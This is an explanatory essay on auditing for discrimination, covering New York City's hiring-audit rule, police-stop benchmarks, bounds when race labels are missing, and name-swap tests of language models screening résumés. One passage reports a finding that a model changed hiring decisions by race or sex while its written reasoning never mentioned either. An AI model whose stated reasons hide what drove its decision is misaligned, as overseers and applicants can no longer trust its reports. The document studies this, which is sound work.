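A category's share of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its rate is. In an audit of a million applicants, a category with 1.9% of them has 19,000 people. That is enough to measure its selection rate to within a percentage point, yet the auditor may exclude its ratio. DCWP's second sample table has only 168 applicants, but the auditor can't exclude its four Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men, because they make up 2.4% of the data. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate, and the auditor compares every other category to that rate. A minimum number of people, or a margin of error beside each ratio, would work better than a minimum share.

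Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Auditors often used the 2% exclusion to leave out the ratios for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always for a category defined by race or by race and sex together. Some of these ratios probably reflect real disparities, but dividing applicants into more, smaller categories would also produce low ratios by chance. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. Many applicants' race or sex was missing from the records.

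Employers with too little data of their own have two alternatives, and both can make an audit less informative. They can pool data with other employers that use the same tool, but the combined rates may hide a disparity at one firm. They can also use test data if there are too few past records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rule doesn't explain. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores couldn't show how the tool treats real applicants.

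Official scrutiny has focused on enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The staff also found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCWP has promised improvements, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which carries out many of the bias audits required by the law. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from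 DCWP in general. Stricter enforcement may lead more employers to publish audits, but the rule would still let them leave out the ratios for the smallest groups and publish the others without margins of error.

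## Handling missing people and missing group labels

Including more applicants in New York's hiring audits would narrow the margins of error, but it would not fill in an applicant's race where nobody recorded it. A larger sample also does not add people whom the records leave out. Police data often have both problems. They usually cover only the people officers stopped, and in many places the officer decides which race to record.

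### Benchmarks for police stops

If a police force stops twice as many Black people as white people, that alone doesn't show whether it discriminates. We also need to know how many people in each group it would have stopped without discrimination. A benchmark test estimates those numbers from another count, such as the number of residents or offenders in each group, and treats any gap that the count doesn't explain as evidence of discrimination.

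*The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an invented town from a 2019 article by Neil and Winship. The town has 100,000 Black residents, of whom 15,000 are offenders, and 100,000 white residents, of whom 10,000 are offenders. Police make stops only in public spaces, which 40,000 Black and 20,000 white residents use.

| Benchmark | Stops of Black people | Stops of white people | Ratio |
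|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 per 100,000 (10%) | 5,000 per 100,000 (5%) | 2.00 |
| Offenders | 10,000 per 15,000 (67%) | 5,000 per 10,000 (50%) | 1.33 |
| Users of public spaces | 10,000 per 40,000 (25%) | 5,000 per 20,000 (25%) | 1.00 |

Officers in this town stop a quarter of the people they see, whatever their race. The first two ratios arise because a larger share of Black residents spend time where the police are.

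The offender benchmark can also hide discrimination, because police stop innocent people too. Suppose officers in a town with the same residents stop 30% of offenders of either race, 8% of innocent Black people and 5% of innocent white people. They make 11,300 stops of Black people and 7,500 of white people, or about 75 stops per 100 offenders in each group. The benchmark shows no disparity, although an innocent Black person is 60% more likely to be stopped than an innocent white person.

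Neil and Winship fault such tests for using the wrong denominator. Weinberger replies that statistics alone can't show which denominator is right. If race is correlated with the use of public spaces but doesn't cause it, the auditor should hold that use constant, which gives the ratio of 1.00. But race may have affected where families could get mortgages, so that Black families ended up in neighbourhoods where people spend more time in public. The use of public spaces would then be a mediator, as the choice of department was at Berkeley. In that case, the ratio of 2.00 reflects the total effect of race and 1.00 its direct effect. The auditor must then decide whether concentrating stops in public spaces is itself discriminatory.

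Weinberger concludes that benchmark figures are not evidence for or against discrimination without further assumptions. That is true, but nobody reads them without some assumptions. If a police force has a record of harassing Black residents, a ratio of 2.00 is a good reason to investigate.

Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who allege discrimination must credibly show that the authorities treated similarly situated people of another race differently before they can obtain internal records. This is hard to do without knowing how the police choose whom to stop. Siegler and Admussen proposed in 2020 that a disparity relative to the general population should suffice. Weinberger would instead let the defence propose a causal model, which would stand unless the prosecution answered with its own and disclosed some of the criteria police use. This is attractive because it puts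 pressure on the prosecution, which has the information.

Speed camera tickets are a better benchmark than a count of residents, because cameras ticket drivers without regard to race. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) found that camera tickets in Chicago matched the racial mix of drivers on the same roads better than police stops did. According to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, police stopped Black drivers more often than their share of the traffic would predict. But speed cameras don't record violations such as broken tail lights or expired plates, so differences in those violations could explain part of the gap.

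Another approach compares police stops before and after dark, because darkness makes it harder for officers to see a driver's race. *Empirical Approaches to Identify Systemic Discrimination in Policing* (Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues) cites two studies in which police were less likely to stop Black drivers at night. The comparison requires the mix of drivers to be the same at both times.

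### Records that begin with a stop

Many studies examine what officers do after a stop, such as whether they search people or use force. In the table below, officers see 1,000 people from each group, and the two groups behave identically. The officers stop everyone they have strong grounds to suspect, but they stop only members of group B on weak grounds, such as a nervous movement.

| | Group A | Group B |
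|---|---|---|
| People officers see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops on strong grounds | 200 | 200 |
| Stops on weak grounds | 0 | 100 |
| All stops | 200 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 40 (20% of stops) | 60 (20% of stops) |

A researcher who has only the last two rows will find that officers treat the groups equally. But officers used force on 20 members of B who would not have been stopped if they had belonged to A. If officers used force in 5% of the stops made on weak grounds, the rate for B would fall to 15%, and the records would seem to show bias against A. Adding a million more stops to the data would not change the result. The health survey that Pfohl and colleagues simulated has a similar fault, because a person's group affected their chance of being in the data.

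Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, work out how to correct for such stops. They make four assumptions:

- Every use of force leads to a record.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make whatever the person's race as in stops they make because of race.
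- Once the analyst has allowed for recorded circumstances such as place and time, officers encounter minority and white people in comparable situations.

Knox and colleagues call the last assumption strong, and nobody can test it without data on the people whom officers did not stop. Given all four, the extra force per stop of a minority person is

(minority rate − white rate) + ρ × (white rate),

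where both rates are uses of force per stop, and ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. In the table, ρ is one third, so the formula gives 0 + 1/3 × 20%, or 6.7%. Over 300 stops, that is the 20 extra uses of force.

Police records alone are consistent with any value of ρ from zero to just below one, so Knox and colleagues took its value from two earlier studies of New York. One compared stops with previous arrests and implied that ρ was 32% for Black people. The other compared how often stops turned up evidence and implied at least 34%. The similarity of these estimates is reassuring, but the first study used stops from 1998 and 1999, and Knox and colleagues applied its figure to 2003–2013.

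In those later years, New York police recorded roughly five million stops and used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual comparison of stopped people implies that about 10% of those uses of force, or 75,000, would not have happened to white people. The corrected figure is 39%, or about 307,000. A simple calculation roughly reproduces it. If 68% of the stops would still have happened (a ρ of 32%), and 90% of the force would still have happened after a stop, then 0.68 × 0.90 = 61% of the force would remain, and the other 39% would be discriminatory. With a ρ of 10%, the discriminatory share would be 19%, and with a ρ of 50% it would be 55%. The case for correcting the usual estimate is therefore stronger than the case for any particular corrected number.

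Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, object that even a correct estimate for people whom police stop can mislead about everyone police see. They construct cases in which officers discriminate against a minority both in making stops and in using force, yet the average effect among stopped people has the opposite sign. They prefer to compare the risk of force per encounter:

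risk ratio = (ratio of force rates per stop) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops) / (minority-to-white ratio among people seen).

For the table, the formula gives 1 × (300/200) / (1,000/1,000) = 1.5. This is correct, since force is used against 6% of B and 4% of A. The formula does not require ρ or the second or third assumption.

Adjusting the ratio requires the racial mix of the people police see, which almost nobody records, so Zhao and colleagues used population surveys instead. In New York, the rate of force per stop was 1.29 times as high for Black people as for white people. Adjustment raised that ratio to 13.6 with one survey and 32.3 with another. The surveys share the faults of using residents as a benchmark, because residents are a poor guide to whom officers meet. For example, the census counted 25 residents in the precinct that covers Central Park. Zhao and colleagues call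 their data crude approximations and did not adjust for people's behaviour. The adjusted ratios therefore also reflect where police patrol and any differences in behaviour, not just how officers react to a person's race.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend studies that start from a selected group, provided they measure discrimination in a later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of people police have arrested and decides whom to charge. The arrest comes before the prosecutor learns the person's race, so it can't be an effect of the prosecutor's bias. If researchers have all the information the prosecutor used, and every kind of case includes both Black and white people, they can measure discrimination in charging by comparing similar cases, even if the police discriminated in making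 arrests. A prosecutor who treats slanted police reports consistently will not be found to discriminate. Gaebler and colleagues intend this, because they are measuring only the discrimination that the prosecutor adds.

They concede that force is a harder case, because the same officer usually decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. They also point out that any starting point leaves out what happened before it. Knox and colleagues start when an officer sees someone, but the officer may be on that street because of who lives there. The two papers disagree less than they appear to. In the table, the equal rates of 20% correctly describe how officers treated the people they had stopped, but not how a person's group affected the risk of force.

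### Bounds when nobody recorded the group

American lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so auditors often use census data to estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in its car loan case against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that such data generally cannot identify the disparity. The lender's file links names and addresses to decisions, and the census links them to race, but neither links race to decisions. If a share p of the applicants in an area get loans, and a share q of them are Black, then the share who are both Black and successful can be anything from

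max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q).

For example, an area might have 60 white and 40 Black applicants, of whom the lender approves 70. At one extreme, it could approve all the white applicants and 10 of the Black ones, giving approval rates of 100% for white applicants and 25% for Black applicants. At the other, it could approve all the Black applicants and 30 of the white ones, giving rates of 100% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants. The gap could be anything from 75 percentage points in favour of white applicants to 50 in favour of Black ones, and having a million applicants in the same proportions would not narrow this range.

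Better clues to race narrow the range of possible gaps. Suppose the same 100 people live in two segregated neighbourhoods. The first has 57 white and 3 Black applicants, and the lender approves 51 of them. The second has 3 white and 37 Black applicants, and the lender approves 19. The lender must have approved between 16 and 22 of the 40 Black applicants, so the approval rate for white applicants is 25 to 50 percentage points higher. The auditor therefore knows the direction of the gap but not its exact size. Clues that predict the decision also narrow the range. If the lender had approved everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the auditor could calculate the gap exactly, whatever the racial mix of each neighbourhood.

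Assumptions can also narrow the range. The strongest is that race has no connection with the decision among people with the same name and address data. It gives a single figure, here a lead of about 33 points for white applicants, but it assumes that the lender treats Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood alike, which an audit should test. A milder assumption is that the link between race and decisions changes only gradually as income rises. In the mortgage data that Kallus and colleagues studied, this assumption only somewhat narrowed the bounds calculated from income.

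Those data covered 14,903 applications for American mortgages, a type of loan for which lenders do record race. Kallus and colleagues hid the race labels and computed bounds on the disparity from each applicant's county, income or both. The bounds always contained the true disparity, but they were so wide that they always included zero too. Sampling error added little to the width, so a larger sample would barely have narrowed them.

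Kallus and colleagues' bounds were more informative for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic variants that affect the right dose are strongly correlated with ancestry. They could show from these variants alone that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients than others.

### Hispanic drivers recorded as white

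A wrong label can be worse than a missing one, because the auditor may not know it is wrong. Until November 2015, Texas state troopers recorded drivers' race using their own judgement. The television station KXAN then reported that they had recorded many Hispanic drivers as white.

*Not so black and white* (Luh, 2022) asked whether some troopers did this to hide bias. The state published figures that could be used for a "hit rate" test, which compares how often searches of each group find contraband. A lower rate for one group suggests that troopers search its members on weaker evidence. A trooper can hide this gap by recording the wrong race for drivers when a search finds nothing. Suppose he finds contraband on 25 of 100 Hispanic drivers and 40 of 100 white drivers. If he records 25 of the failed Hispanic searches as white, the hit rates become 33% (25 of 75) and 32% (40 of 125), and the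 test no longer shows a lower rate for Hispanic drivers.

Honest mistakes about a driver's ethnicity should be equally common whether or not a search finds anything. Luh therefore compared labels after failed and successful searches between 2010 and 2015. The study counted drivers as Hispanic if they had an address in a Spanish-speaking country, or if they lived in a postcode that was at least 75% Hispanic and had a surname for which at least about 90% of holders were Hispanic. In about 26% of the nearly 49,000 searches of these drivers, the recorded race differed from this estimate. Mismatches were 2.3 percentage points more common after failed searches.

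Luh interprets the difference as evidence that troopers were concealing bias. But troopers may also have completed the forms more carefully when they found drugs, because those cases often lead to an arrest and a court case. Most of the mislabelling happened regardless of what the search found, perhaps because many troopers regarded "Hispanic" as an ethnicity and "white" as the race.

Mislabelling drivers distorts the hit rate test whatever the troopers' motive. In the official records, troopers found contraband in 27.7% of searches of Hispanic drivers and 38.1% of searches of white drivers. With Luh's estimated labels, the gap grew from about 10 points to about 15. For the quarter of troopers with the highest estimated bias, mislabelling raised the recorded Hispanic hit rate by about 6 points, enough to make these troopers look unbiased.

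The estimates for individual troopers are much less precise, with an average standard error of 50 percentage points. When Luh moved these estimates towards the average, as a multilevel model does, their standard deviation fell from 28 points to 6. Most of the apparent variation between troopers was therefore noise, and a police force should not discipline anyone based on such an estimate.

Luh's method needs at least some correct labels. ProPublica found that deputies in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, had issued 1,065 tickets over nearly six years to drivers named Lopez, Rodriguez, Martinez, Hernandez or Garcia, and had labelled none of them Hispanic. Nobody can calculate a gap between Hispanic and white drivers from labels like these.

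### Better records and their cost to privacy

The simplest remedy is to ask people which group they belong to. In November 2015, the director of the Texas Department of Public Safety told legislators that asking would end the inaccurate reporting (Texas Tribune, 2015), and the department soon required it. In Luh's data, the most biased troopers' recorded hit rate for Hispanics then fell by about 10 points relative to that of troopers who had shown no bias.

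Linking records can recover missing people as well as missing labels. Knox and colleagues propose taking a random sample of cars that pass highway cameras and matching their number plates to registrations and police records. This would supply the table's row for the people officers see, which police data lack. Researchers could then estimate how race affects a driver's overall risk of a ticket, a search or force, though not whether race caused any particular stop. The method would not work for shootings because they are too rare.

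Linked records can also show how one agency's labels differ from better ones. *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) compared the race that agencies recorded with a composite measure and used the differences to correct federal imprisonment figures. The official figures had substantially underestimated imprisonment rates for white, Black and Native American people.

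If neither remedy is possible, an auditor can still report bounds. A single figure based on guessed labels obscures the assumption behind it, even though it looks more useful.

All of these remedies except bounds require someone to hold more personal information. A list of customers' race or religion can leak, or help a prejudiced manager discriminate. The camera study would create a record of where people had driven. Kallus and colleagues note that patients are often reluctant to state their race because they fear discrimination. If the most fearful refuse, the data will again leave out people who matter.

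An auditor can reduce the risk by collecting fewer labels. In the previous section's example, about 680 people per group were enough to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. A lender with a million customers could ask only a random sample and keep the answers away from its loan officers. Checking decisions about credit or jobs is worth that small risk. The choice is harder for very small groups, because the auditor may need a label for every member, and even a published rate can expose someone who is the only member of the group in an office.

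The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Its ordinary rules for personal data cover sex and age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. They may process this sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, pseudonymise the data, document why they need it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

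The article also forbids passing the data to other parties, which makes an independent audit harder. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Auditors need to check which version applies on the date of their audit. The exception concerns AI, so an employer that wants to know whether its human recruiters discriminate by ethnicity needs another legal basis to collect the labels.

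## Testing an algorithm by changing only the group label

An auditor who can run an algorithm doesn't need to collect data on anyone's race or sex, because they can write it into the file themselves. In a paired test, the auditor submits two copies of a file that differ only in the signal of group membership, usually the name. If a hiring program accepts a résumé from "Emily Koch" and rejects the same résumé from "Latoya Coleman", differences in education or experience can't explain the result.

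Economists developed such tests for employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, summarise two of the best known. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that invented résumés they had sent to employers in Boston and Chicago got about 50% more callbacks with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms.

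### Why pairing prevents a reversal

In a paired test, each file appears once under each group label, so the two groups have the same composition on every other trait in the file. By the equal-composition theorem, no later division of the files can produce a reversal. Overlap is also perfect, because every stratum contains the same number of files from each group.

Only the pairs in which the two copies get different decisions affect the result. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the copy with the white name gets a callback, c the number in which only the copy with the Black name does, and N the number of all pairs. The gap in callback rates is

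(b − c) / N.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs. They found that b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of white names.

Pairing doesn't stop opposite biases from cancelling out, because a model can favour white names in some files and Black names in others. It also doesn't equalise traits of the names themselves. If the white names in a test are more common than the Black ones, the groups differ in name familiarity, and splitting the results by familiarity could still reverse them.

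Employers are harder to test than algorithms. A recruiter who received one résumé under two names would notice, so researchers usually send different files or spread the names over different vacancies. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), which covered 9,220 job openings, some openings received no application with a Black-sounding name. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average over thousands of openings, but researchers learn little about any one employer from it. A program can process both copies of a file independently, and an auditor can submit thousands of pairs to the same program.

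### Résumé tests of language models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar texts are. They put names from four groups on 554 real résumés and selected the 10% that best matched each job description. Each comparison of two groups had 27 tests, one for each model in each of nine occupations. Résumés with white names were selected significantly more often in 85% of the tests by race, and those with Black names in 9%. Résumés with male names were selected more often in 52% of the tests by sex, and those with female names in 11%.

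The intersectional results were more extreme. White men's names were favoured over Black men's in all 27 tests. Black women's names were favoured over Black men's in 18 tests and disfavoured in four, while white women's names were favoured over white men's in seven and disfavoured in five. Women's names were therefore favoured more often within each race, although men's names were favoured more often overall. The theorem that pairing prevents a reversal like this assumes a single cut-off, whereas each comparison here selected the top 10% of a different pool. The figures are also counts of significant tests, which don't reflect the size of each gap.

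An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned names at random, which in a sample this large has much the same effect as submitting each résumé twice with only the name changed. The table gives the scores relative to those of white men with similar qualifications.

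| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 | +0.04 |

The overall gap between Black and white candidates was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish clearly from chance. But Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, and Black women scored 0.16 above white women. These differences partly cancelled out, so a test of race alone would have missed most of them. They are small on a scale of 100, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely than similar white women.

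VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the result to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found racial gaps in the opposite direction. They gave commercial and open models real IT résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added details such as a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks did not test combinations of race and sex.

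Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models, testing 14 on the same 24,024 pairs. They asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Nine of the other 13 significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favoured men, by 1.9 points. Of the 12 others tested for sex, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

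These results and the lower scores for Black men in VoxDev's summary can both be true, because a model that marks down Black men and favours Black women by more will favour Black candidates on average. Gao and colleagues put names from all four groups on their files for the test of sex, so their data could be used to check whether this happened, but they report only the gaps for race and for sex.

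The penalty for Black men doesn't appear in every kind of test. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job-seekers of a stated race and sex and rated their interest in job advertisements. When the advertisements contained coded exclusionary language, models playing Black women and Black men gave almost identical ratings (6.80 and 6.78 out of 10), the lowest of any race. Differences between the sexes were negligible within each race. This doesn't refute the résumé results, because the models weren't judging candidates.

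### Why the studies disagree

The result depends on which model is tested. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, names and files, so the differences in results, from 2.1 points in favour of white names to 3.0 in favour of Black names, must come from the models. They suggest that developers' later training against bias first overcorrected the old preference for white names and then moved closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, but only one model in the study dates from 2023. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, still favoured Black names by 1.6 points.

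Differences between models don't explain every disagreement, however. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. Those studies may have used different versions, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé studies that disagreed about the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive bias by race and sex, and the other found none.

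The prompt can also create or remove a gap. Karvonen and Marks kept the résumés and models fixed and added public information about Meta. When three commercial models answered only yes or no, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models were told to reason before answering, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10%. For that last test, an older version of Claude replaced one that rejected nearly everyone. Removing Meta's language about diversity, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little difference.

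The result also depends on which names the test uses. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of texts as the Black names, roughly matching the ratio of the two populations. When they used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 52% of the tests and white names in 22%. Testing more résumés would not show which list is right, because the first suits asking how the models would treat typical applicants and the second suits separating the effect of race from that of familiarity. Even the second list may not fully separate them, because some of its white names, such as Wilbert and Bennie, may suggest an older man.

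The type of job seems to matter less, at least in An and colleagues' data. GPT-3.5 favoured women and marked down Black men both in jobs with many women or Black workers and in jobs with few. Wilson and Caliskan found differences between occupations, but these did not follow the make-up of the workforce. Smaller studies report more variation. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job a lower score with a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Another model gave a well-qualified candidate in human resources a higher score with either name than with none. Adding a name can therefore change a score, and an auditor who compares a named file with an anonymous one could mistake this for an effect of sex.

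Some of the disagreement is probably noise. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that models comparing two candidates side by side tend to favour the one shown in a particular position. A recent audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found that ties and position preferences mattered as much as the demographic effects. An auditor can correct for the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders. Small changes in set-up can also have large effects. In Gao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the sex test, with the same instructions. This 32-point difference between two versions of one experiment is a good reason not to generalise from a gap of one or two points.

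### Changes that average out

GPT-oss-120b had no significant racial gap, but changing the name changed its decision in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, or 12%. It called only the white-named candidate in 1,382 of those pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 1,421, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. GPT-3.5-turbo had a clear racial gap but changed its decision about half as often, in 6% of pairs.

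*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of instability in nearly one million summaries of résumés. Four models summarised each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the candidate's fit for the job. The researchers then had two models score thousands of the candidates from 1 to 10.

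When the judging models read the full résumés, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentence, these group differences almost vanished, but individual scores became less stable. With a pass mark of 6, changing the name changed one judge's decision in 10.2% of comparisons, up from 2.9% with the full résumé. For the other judge, the rate rose from 5.6% to 8.8%. Someone who checked only the group averages would have concluded that using the assessment sentence had fixed the problem.

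This instability may have little to do with race. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each file twice with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the wording of the assessment, rerunning the file unchanged did too. Most of these files were therefore borderline cases, where almost any disturbance could change the assessment. The candidate could still reasonably complain that the decision was arbitrary, but not that the model disfavours a group. To distinguish arbitrariness from group bias, an auditor should rerun each file with the same name and with another name from the same group.

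The model's own explanation can't replace these comparisons. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning didn't mention race or sex in any of these cases.

### Class, age and proxies

A name can suggest more than race or sex. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names associated with Black Americans led people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. A model that rejects "Jamal" and accepts "Connor" may be responding to the class it associates with each name. An auditor can use several names per group and match them for class and age, but must decide which associations are part of race and which are separate from it.

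A paired test can also miss discrimination through proxies, which are traits that stand in for race or sex. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men have had a career break. A program ignores names and interviews 60% of applicants without a break and 20% of those with one.

- It interviews 360 + 80 = 440 women, or 44%.
- It interviews 540 + 20 = 560 men, or 56%.

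A paired test would find no gap, because the career break stays in the file when the name changes. The test measures only the direct effect of the name. Finding no gap is reassuring if career breaks predict job performance well. If they don't, the program passes the test even though it rejects women for a bad reason.

Removing names from real applications has the same limitation. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers infer sex from other clues in an anonymous résumé. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study in which women's résumés were more likely to contain words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's were more likely to contain words such as "repaired" and "competed".

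An auditor can also test a proxy by changing it, but only if somebody has thought of that proxy. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds awards and roles in organisations that suggest a candidate's group. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so the researchers used a separate set of examples to find the pattern of activity inside the open models that distinguished Black from white candidates. Neutralising that pattern removed most of the gap between colleges, which suggests that the models were inferring race.

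### Two pools of résumés with opposite results

The average effect of changing a name depends on which résumés are tested. Suppose a model accepts 60% of graduates when their résumés have white names and 66% when the same résumés have Black names. For people without a degree, the rates are 30% with white names and 20% with Black names. One auditor takes 1,000 résumés from a university careers service, and another takes 1,000 from a public job centre.

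| Source of résumés | Graduates | Non-graduates | Accepted with white names | Accepted with Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers service | 800 | 200 | 540 (54.0%) | 568 (56.8%) |
| Job centre | 300 | 700 | 390 (39.0%) | 338 (33.8%) |

The first auditor reports that the model favours Black candidates by 2.8 points, and the second that it favours white candidates by 5.2 points. Both tests are perfectly paired, and neither contains a reversal. A third auditor whose pool was 62.5% graduates would find no gap. Adding a million résumés from each source would make the three estimates more precise but would not reconcile them.

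Reporting graduates and non-graduates separately would reveal the pattern, but only if the auditor thought to divide the files that way. If an employer wants a single figure, the best files to use are those of people who apply for its jobs. If Black applicants complain about their own treatment, the auditor should use their files, just as the right mix of departments for judging a complaint by women at Berkeley was the mix that women applied to.

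Few published tests use such files. Karvonen and Marks used about 110 résumés from one industry. Gao and colleagues and An and colleagues built profiles for entry-level jobs, and Nghiem and colleagues assembled work histories from official descriptions of occupations. Their results are averages over different pools, which may explain some of the disagreement between them. The results are also poor evidence about a senior post at a particular firm.

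### Whether race can change alone

A more basic objection is that nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. American courts have often described discrimination in terms of such a change. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Pearl's book on causality quotes a ruling that tells courts to ask whether an employer would have treated a worker the same way if only the worker's race had differed.

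Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. In her view, race is made by social practices, including where people live and how others treat them, so it can't be attached to an otherwise raceless person. She also argues that measuring an effect is not enough to identify discrimination, because calling an act discriminatory means judging it wrong. That judgment also requires an account of what the category means in a society and a moral theory of how people should be treated given that meaning.

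The usual reply is that a paired test changes a signal of race rather than the person. Gaebler and colleagues define the effect of race as the effect of the race a decision-maker perceives, which a researcher can alter by changing the name on an application or the description in a police report. They connect this effect to disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a trait such as race.

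Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that perceived race can't be separated from the rest of the file either, because readers interpret the other facts in light of it. Suppose two police files both state that the arrest took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the location unremarkable if the suspect is Black and surprising if he is white, so the same fact has a different meaning in each file. The argument extends to sex, since a reader may assume a two-year career break was maternity leave if the applicant has a woman's name and unemployment if the applicant has a man's.

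Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that deciding which facts to hold equal is partly a moral choice, because it involves a view about which similarities entitle two people to the same treatment. They do not reject the findings of the well-known employer studies, but they think calling those findings discrimination depends on moral premises that researchers rarely state.

The reply is strong but limited when the test is applied to an algorithm. Replacing one name with another is a definite operation that anyone can repeat, and they can observe whether the decision changes. But the objection is about what the model responded to and whether that response was wrong. Still, few people will need a theory of race to see the problem when a program rejects a qualified applicant because of her name.

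In their reply, though, Gaebler and colleagues accept that their measure leaves out disparate impact and any earlier discrimination. In one American county, prosecutors charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly identical rates. Yet 464 of the 748 people they charged, or 62%, were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's residents. If prosecuting drug possession doesn't serve the community's goals, Gaebler and colleagues consider this burden discriminatory, even though prosecutors treated similar cases alike.

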